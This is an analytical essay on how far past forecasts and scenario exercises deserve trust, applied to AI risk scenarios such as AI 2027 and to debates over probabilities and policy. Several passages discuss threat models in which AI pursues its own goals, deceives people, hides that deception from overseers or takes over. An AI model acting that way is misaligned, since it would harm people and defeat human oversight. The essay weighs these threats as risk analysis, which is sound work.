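In 2010 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor best known for predicting that machines will overtake human intelligence, graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, then divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. About 43% of their verdicts were true or weakly true, and about 43% were false or weakly false. When volunteers later graded the book's predictions for 2019, they judged only about a quarter true or weakly true.

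Much of the difference probably comes from how strictly the graders read the text. Kurzweil often wrote that a technology would be common, and he tended to give himself credit if it merely existed. Neither side had to be dishonest, because a forecaster remembers what he meant, while a stranger has only what he wrote. The stranger's grade is more useful to other people because they will act on what he wrote.

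TechCast, a forecasting project, reports even better results. According to Kott and Perconti, its founder, William Halal, found that its ten-year forecasts missed by only about one to three years on average. Fye's rule would count most forecasts with errors of that size as successes, but only about 38% of the six-to-ten-year forecasts in his study succeeded. TechCast may be better than most forecasters, and its experts may have revised their estimates often. An outside team with access to the original forecasts could check both explanations.

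Forecasters do not always grade themselves generously. When the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, it chose a method of averaging that made its forecast look worse. The conservation scan's organisers also graded themselves, and reported that three of their 15 issues had not emerged. Having an outsider repeat the grading would still be useful, especially where the categories are as loose as "moderate" and "widespread".

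Holden Karnofsky avoided the problem by paying an outside team to grade predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Of the predictions the team could clearly call right or wrong, 44% of Asimov's were right, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought Asimov and Clarke had done well and Heinlein badly. All three had made their predictions casually, often decades ahead, and had no training in probability. Karnofsky argued that people who study AI more carefully today could reasonably hope to do at least as well, so their forecasts should not be dismissed as hopeless.

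Dan Luu looked at famous futurists and found much worse records. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's at about 3%. The few people with good records mostly knew a subject in detail and had thought about why earlier predictions had failed. Luu also criticised Karnofsky's graders for giving too much credit to easy or vague predictions.

The two writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Karnofsky asked whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and a record of about 44% on varied and often difficult questions is some evidence that it is not. Luu asked whether people should trust famous futurists, and a record of 7% is good evidence that they should not. They also studied different kinds of people. Futurists get attention mainly by making bold forecasts, which science-fiction writers do not need to do to become famous. Luu's group therefore probably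 contains more people who exaggerate than Karnofsky's, for the same reason that the economists who called the most extreme outcomes had poor records overall.

### From accuracy to usefulness

For a piece of foresight to be useful in the most direct way, it has to cover what happens, someone has to act on it, and the action has to help. The chance of all three is a product:

chance of being useful = chance that the work covers what happens × chance that someone then acts on it × chance that the action then helps

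If these chances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, their product is 0.045, so about one piece of work in 22 would be useful in this way.

These numbers are illustrative, but the first two have some basis in evidence. Tetlock's forecasters gave a probability above 50% to about a third of the border changes that happened. By Pierre Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after he presented them. The British government had completed eight of the 22 recommendations (36%) from Exercise Cygnus by June 2020. The last number is close to a guess. Shell's restraint in building refineries probably helped the company and its nuclear investment did not, but two decisions at one company cannot establish a rate. Shell and Cygnus are also famous cases, so ordinary scenario reports may lead to action less often.

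The result depends heavily on the three chances. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it is 0.6%, and if they are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, it is about 25%. Nobody has measured all three for the same set of scenarios, so both figures are possible.

A base rate of 4.5% would still produce plenty of success stories. If 20 organisations each ran one independent exercise, there would be a 60% chance that at least one could truthfully say foresight had helped. The work could also be a good investment for the organisations it did not help. At 4.5%, an exercise pays for itself on average if a success is worth more than about 22 times the combined cost of the exercise and the preparations that follow from it. A success could quite plausibly be worth that much to a large oil company or a government facing a pandemic.

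The total is the product of the three chances, so doubling any one of them doubles it. If the chance of action rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the total would rise from 4.5% to 9%, as it would if the forecasters became twice as good at covering what happens. Raising the chance of action is probably much easier. British health officials left Exercise Alice with 12 sensible actions and assigned none of them to anyone. Naming a person and a deadline for each would have taken almost no effort, whereas nobody knows how to double the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

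People who run foresight programmes usually have better evidence about whether their forecasts were accurate than about whether anyone acted on them. Yokoo treats the 70% success rate as a sign of the Japanese surveys' "substantial value", but does not identify any research programmes the government started or stopped because of them. In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019), the organisers of the conservation scan repeat a suggestion that it could be the most effective money Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has ever spent. They may be right, since a scan is cheap and microplastics became a major issue, but journalists and campaigners were also drawing attention to microplastics during those ten years. To show that the scan itself had an effect, the organisers would need an example such as a conservation charity that changed its plans after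 reading it, before similar charities did.

The formula also leaves out some benefits and harms. The masks that the United States bought because of bird flu were useful in a different pandemic, so foresight work can help even when it does not anticipate what happens. The 1976 swine flu vaccine hurt people, although the feared pandemic never came. Some defenders of scenarios would add that the formula omits the main benefit, because scenarios can teach managers to think better even if no scenario resembles the future.

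### Do scenarios improve thinking?

This defence is reasonable, and Wack made it himself. It can also be tested, because if it is right, people who have worked with scenarios should make better decisions than similar people who have not. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) compared students who used scenario planning with students who used other planning tools. They found that the full scenario process reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a gain or as a loss. This is direct evidence of a benefit that does not depend on prediction. But the students were doing an exercise, and a smaller bias in one task does not guarantee better decisions years later.

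Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experienced professionals judging long-term investments in transport. After using a scenario, the professionals tended to think better of an investment that did well in it and worse of one that did badly. They also moved towards more flexible investments, as defenders of scenarios would hope, because flexibility helps in many futures. The effect on their views of individual investments is more worrying, because a badly chosen scenario can make decisions worse if it changes people's minds regardless of how likely it is.

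A business simulation can come closer to measuring results. Researchers can give several teams identical imaginary companies, randomly assign them to analyse multiple scenarios or plan for a single future, and compare their profits after the same shocks. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the designers also choose the shocks. If they choose a sudden change that the scenario teams have just discussed, the result will overstate the method's value, and if the market stays calm, the time spent on scenarios will look wasted. A simulation can therefore show whether considering several futures helps people adapt, but not how often real planners will consider the right ones.

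The best-known evidence from real companies is *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), by René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum. In 2008, they estimated how much foresight each of several dozen large companies needed, given how complex and changeable its business was, and compared this with how well developed its foresight practices were. In 2015, the companies whose practices had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their stock market value had grown three times as fast.

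These differences are large, and the study's design has two strengths. Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight seven years before they measured the results, so managers could not have exaggerated their foresight to explain those results. They also counted a company with more foresight than it needed as badly matched, so companies did not rate well just because they could afford large planning departments.

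But the main difficulty is reverse causation, meaning that success may lead to foresight rather than result from it. A profitable company has money for a foresight team and managers with time to listen to it, and companies that do well often keep doing well. Suppose foresight has no effect, and 30 of 50 strong companies practise it but only ten of 50 weak ones do. Seven years later, 60% of the strong companies and 20% of the weak ones are beating their industry. That puts 20 of the 40 companies with foresight ahead (50%), but only 20 of the 60 without it (33%).

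Measuring foresight first does not remove this problem, because the strong companies were already strong in 2008. Good managers could also cause both the foresight and the profits. Survivorship bias may add to the difference, since a company that went bankrupt or was taken over before 2015 would have no results to compare. If companies with foresight took larger risks, the study could leave out their worst failures.

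A large organisation could learn more from its own offices than from a comparison with rivals. If it has 40 regional offices and can afford scenario workshops for only 20, it can choose the 20 by lottery. After five years, it can compare the two groups' decisions and results, including those of any office that has closed.

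## How much weight AI risk scenarios should get

Nobody can run such a lottery for AI risk scenarios, because the world will develop advanced AI only once. Anyone deciding how seriously to take a scenario has to start from records of other things, and the answer depends heavily on which record they choose.

### Three reference classes

A reader might class AI 2027 with forecasts about computing, which have a good record. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications good and on time.

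A reader might class an AI risk scenario with past warnings of social catastrophe. The alarms about famine in the 1970s, swine flu in 1976, bird flu in 2005 and swine flu in 2009 all raised fears far greater than the harm that followed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. With four real misses and no hits, the rule gives the next alarm a one in six chance of being right, or about 17%.

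A third reader might say that human extinction has no precedent. Modern humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the same rule gives a risk of about 0.03% for the next century.

The highest of these figures is 2,400 times the lowest, and all three have weaknesses. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were about machines that people would buy and use, not machines with aims of their own. The four alarms were hand-picked and leave out Covid-19 and Y2K. None of the 3,000 centuries contained advanced AI. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* about counting the deaths AI has caused so far. The count would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but only from current AI, which isn't what people are worried about.

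In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that AI extinction has no usable reference class. They describe a spectrum that starts with coin tosses, where past experience is a very good guide. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to predict. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI extinction much further along the spectrum. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

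Narayanan and Kapoor use a reference class themselves when they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct.

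### Capability, deployment, harm and response

The three starting figures differ so much partly because they are estimates of different things. A takeover scenario combines at least four claims, each with its own track record.

| Part of the scenario | Most relevant record | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI automates AI research | Forecasts of computing and AI progress | Trends are a fair guide for a few years, and forecasters have often been too cautious |
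| Deployment: companies and governments come to depend on AI | The spread of earlier technologies and of AI since 2022 | Individuals adopt quickly, the wider economy slowly |
| Harm: AI pursues its own goals and overpowers people | Tests of weaker models | Very little about superintelligent AI |
| Response: people see the danger but fail to stop it | Responses to pandemics, Y2K and other warnings | Results range from thorough repairs to a list of actions nobody carried out |

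A review of recent forecasts by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows the difference between the first two records. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. AI helped prove one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Yet he and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

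AI's slow effect on the economy is weaker evidence against a takeover scenario than it seems. The AI 2027 group argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to install AI systems, for example, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The takeover scenario also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could come to rely on AI while most offices and factories changed little.

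Capability forecasts have weak points too. In a review of *AI 2027*, Inference Magazine agreed that AI would probably learn to do all the coding at an AI company, but thought this could happen at any time from 2027 to 2035. In the scenario, such an AI speeds up research fivefold. The reviewer expected between a 20% improvement and a threefold one, because AI researchers already have more ideas than they have computing power to test. There is no long record of how automated coding affects the speed of research, so a forecaster who predicts test scores well may still get this effect wrong.

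Suppose reasonable people put the capability claim at 60–90%, deployment at 50–90% and a failed response at 30–70%, each assuming the earlier steps. Multiplying the three low figures gives 9%, and multiplying the three high ones gives 57%, about a sixfold difference. The largest disagreement is over the harm step, which also has the poorest track record. If estimates for it run from 0.5% to 50%, that step alone can change the answer a hundredfold.

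### Evidence from AI itself

People can measure what AI systems do as well as rely on reference classes. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. He had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but new data persuaded him that four months was closer.

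Another reason for the update was partly a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a skilled person three years, but he lowered this to one year because a new model impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, AI would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner. A reader who trusts METR's data but not Kokotajlo's impression of the model can accept only part of the update.

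Measured trends are mainly evidence about capability. The most relevant evidence about whether capable models would cause harm is how they behave, especially when they could deceive people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem that companies can detect and correct, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable AI to hide its deception.

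Likelihood ratios show why some observations should matter more than others. Suppose someone gives the harm step a 5% chance of being true. If deception in staged tests has a 90% chance of appearing when the step is true and a 60% chance when it is false, seeing it raises the estimate only to about 7%. Now suppose a model secretly pursuing one goal for months in real use had a 30% chance of being seen when the step is true and a 3% chance when it is false. Seeing this would raise the estimate from 5% to about 34%, while a careful search that found nothing like it would lower the estimate to just under 4%.

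None of this evidence depends on the success stories about Shell or Event 201. METR's measurements would be the same even if Shell's scenarios had never influenced a decision. People whose concern about AI rests on such measurements therefore have no reason to give it up because those stories are weaker than they seemed. But anyone who raised their estimate of AI risk because "experts warned us about Covid-19 too" should undo that increase.

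Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which it keeps building better versions of itself. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That speedup is a step toward recursive self-improvement, but it is still far from the explosive growth in the AI 2027 scenario.

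### What detail does to a story

In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail fit Linda better, and people mistook this for a higher probability.

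The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks readers of AI 2027 make the same mistake. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), he calls the scenario a work of fiction whose thriller techniques hide gaps in the argument. He supposes that the takeover ending needs eight independent developments and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight is then about 1 in 26 billion.

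Marcus is right that each added requirement lowers the probability, but his total depends almost entirely on the 5%.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

The steps are not independent either. An AI that excelled at research would make several later breakthroughs more likely, so their chances should be higher once the first step has happened. Marcus assumed independence for simplicity, but with eight steps that assumption can change the answer enormously.

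The danger a story describes can be much more probable than the story itself. If AI could take over in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the total risk would be 20%, even though each story would be 99% likely to be wrong. Marcus says both that a late step would delay the scenario and that a missing one would make it fail. The difference matters because a delay would give governments more time but would not remove the risk. He also wrote that he could not promise AGI would take more than ten years, and that the world was unprepared for it.

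Marcus's sceptical predictions about AI's abilities have also been wrong at times. Todd notes that when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted AI's rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Such misses are a good reason to discount his doubts about what AI will be able to do, but they have little bearing on his doubts that AI would choose to harm people.

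In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but warned that averages are misleading when the risk depends on a long chain of extremely uncertain steps. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 50%. The average risk is about 6.5%, but in three of the four possible combinations the risk is 0.5% or less, and in the fourth it is 25%. A government with this estimate probably faces a small danger but may face a very large one, so it would be worth spending a lot to find out which.

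A detailed story can hide uncertainty. The scenario had to pick a single date for a superhuman coder, but Inference Magazine's reviewer noticed that Lifland's estimate of the time needed to overcome one remaining obstacle ranged from two weeks to 18 months, and his estimate for another ranged from one month to four years.

Lifland told AXRP that the group accepted this trade-off because specific claims give other people something to disagree with. The group wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than it was. This only partly worked, since many readers focused on the year 2027. Few of them probably know that Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would require so little of it.

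### When a scenario is worth acting on

A scenario can justify a decision even if it will probably never come true. Acting on it is worthwhile on average if:

chance of usefulness × benefit > cost + expected harm of being steered wrong

The expected harm is the chance that the scenario leads people to make a damaging decision, multiplied by the damage. With the earlier illustrative chance of 4.5%, a cost of 1 and an expected harm of 0.5, the benefit must exceed 1.5 ÷ 0.045, or about 33.

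| Chance of usefulness | Cost | Expected harm | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.6% | 1 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4.5% | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| 4.5% | 1 | 5 | 133 |

The 4.5% chance includes a 30% chance that anyone will act on the scenario, which is appropriate when deciding whether to pay for a scenario exercise. A minister deciding whether to act can leave that factor out, which raises the chance from 4.5% to 15% and lowers the required benefit from 33 to 10. The same scenario can therefore deserve more weight in the minister's decision than in the budget decisions of the organisation that wrote it.

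People who publicise AI risk scenarios rarely estimate the last term, the harm of being steered wrong. Marcus thinks it is large for AI 2027. He argues that stories about imminent AGI help AI companies raise money, and that a plot about conflict between the United States and China encourages both governments to race. Scenarios intended to slow the race could speed it up. This is plausible, but Marcus gives no example of an investor or official who acted differently because of AI 2027. Lifland thinks the scenario did some good because people who came to AI safety through it may have a clearer picture of the danger, but he doesn't measure this either. The required benefit could be 33 if the term is 0.5, or 133 if it is 5.

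Reversible measures need a smaller benefit to be worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs 1 a year for 20 years, the danger has a 5% chance of being real, and the measure has a 50% chance of working if it is. The measure then has a 2.5% chance of helping. If the government can't stop it early, it costs 20, so the benefit if it works must exceed 800. Now suppose research will show after two years whether the danger is real, and the government can stop if it isn't. The government then has a 95% chance of paying 2 and a 5% chance of paying 20, an average of 2.9, so the benefit only has to exceed 116.

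A rule that AI companies must report serious incidents is a measure of this kind that risks fairly little, because a government can repeal it if the reports prove useless. The scenario recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is at the other extreme. Semafor describes the group's proposed pause in AI research as temporary, and governments could lift it. But nobody could recover the benefits lost in the meantime, such as treatments for people who had died, and officials might be reluctant to give up their new powers.

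History offers some reassurance about giving governments extraordinary powers to address AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) describes how the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan present this as a warning against overreaction, but it is also an example of a government reversing a costly technology policy.

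Inaction can be irreversible too. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies. People who fear superintelligence see building it as the irreversible step and a pause as the cautious one. Their argument is strong if the danger is real, but it does not help establish how likely the danger is.

### The dispute over probabilities

The rule for action requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of AI extinction well enough for public policy. Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past events or from a reliable theory. Scientists use both for asteroids, because they can count small impacts and calculate the effects of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters can only report a feeling as a number.

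In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's record on other questions cannot settle who is right about the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. Showing that the other forecaster is better would still take roughly 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Superforecasters' strong records on elections and wars therefore cannot show whether they exaggerate very small risks. The example assumes that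 the tiny probabilities are correct, so it cannot show that anyone is exaggerating the risk from AI.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that assigning probabilities to unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and so had a stake in the answer. A summary on the piece's page lists two of the benefits: people can see who accurately predicts AI progress, and the probabilities complement scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the first, since they support forecasting AI test scores and economic effects. The dispute is mainly about whether skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting extinction, and no record exists that could show that it does.

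The AI 2027 group's best reply is that people must still decide what to do about a risk even if they refuse to estimate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI takeover with nuclear war, calling takeover a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The group points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group warns against assuming that people should act as if a situation were safe when they are very uncertain about it.

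This logic is sound, but the group's examples are less convincing. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's March 2020 distinction between "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes quickly. The growthers were right. The group expects the complaint that it has picked one success, and replies that it is only asking people to use the best tools they have for uncertain decisions. But the growthers also had daily case counts. Covid-19 is therefore a good comparison for the claim that AI's abilities are growing quickly, which people can measure, but a poor one for the claim that AI will want to take over.

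The group also lists four problems that people wish they had tackled earlier: climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. All four became serious, so the list has the same flaw as a list of famous scenarios. A fair comparison would also include early preparations for problems that never developed.

Others argue that the stakes are so high that even a tiny probability justifies drastic action. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is to exist. An official could reach a similar conclusion with finite stakes, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths would outweigh almost any ordinary drawback of acting.

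The argument has a serious gap, because high stakes also increase the harm of a mistaken policy. Suppose strict licensing has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do 1,000,000 units of harm and a 0.5% chance of causing an equally bad one. Its expected benefit is 5,000 units. If the chance of causing one is 1.5%, the expected benefit is −5,000 units. Making the catastrophes ten times worse multiplies both figures by ten but does not show which is correct.

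Narayanan and Kapoor think strict limits on who can have powerful AI might make catastrophe more likely. Such limits would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and if a breakthrough made training cheap, the limits could fail while society was unprepared. But this is also a causal claim about an unprecedented situation. One reader of their 2024 essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts about AI were so unreliable. The reader also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

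Their strongest argument is about legitimacy. They write that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their May 2026 essay, they turn this into a test, under which an intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts activity before there is clear evidence of harm, falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing powerful models would meet at least the first two conditions. Hiring more AI specialists in government would meet none, so a scenario too weak to justify the ban could still justify the hiring.

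### Testing plans without probabilities

Some scenario planners avoid the dispute by asking how a plan would perform in several futures, without estimating how likely each one is. Convergence Analysis, for example, combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which produces nine scenarios. A planner can then look for a policy that works in all nine.

The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as factors are added. One study of European competition law used factors with 486 possible combinations, and a study of AI risk had more than 15 million. The AI risk researchers reduced these to four by asking experts what they expected. As Convergence Analysis notes, the four are useful as predictions only if the experts' forecasts are. The scenarios therefore still depend on probability judgments, but these were made at an earlier stage, where a reader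 is less likely to notice them.

Probabilities matter again when no policy works well in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models because they spread power and help defenders, but they admit that such models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Suppose openness brings 10 units of benefit if AI remains a normal technology and 100 units of harm if it becomes dangerous. Openness is then the better policy only if the chance of danger is below one in 11, or about 9%. An official can use this result without a precise estimate, since anyone who puts the chance at 0.4% or 3% should support openness, while someone who puts it at 20% should oppose it.

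Scenario writing can also expose a weak plan before anyone adopts it. While working on the hopeful ending of AI 2027, Lifland and his colleagues tried to write a version in which humanity would survive even if two or three months were too short to make AI safe. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because competition between the United States and China left too little time. Such a path may still exist, but they learned from the attempt which problem a plan would have to solve, and they spent much of the next year working on international agreements for AI 2040.

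Both sides of the dispute agree on several measures. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with members of the AI 2027 group. They all supported independent audits of advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and research on controlling AI that might be misaligned. These measures are attractive because they would help across a wide range of estimates of the danger.

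Opponents can agree and both be wrong. The same essay predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and by the autumn of 2026 that forecast had failed, at least in mathematics. But the measures do not depend on the forecast, and faster progress makes most of them more urgent.

Another reason to start early is that preparation takes time. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee transformative AI, so they cannot wait until it exists. If building an office of competent AI auditors takes three years and clear evidence of danger arrives one year before the danger does, a government that waits for the evidence will be two years late. If the danger never appears, the government will have paid for auditors it did not need, though they could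 still check AI systems for ordinary faults.

Despite this agreement, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.
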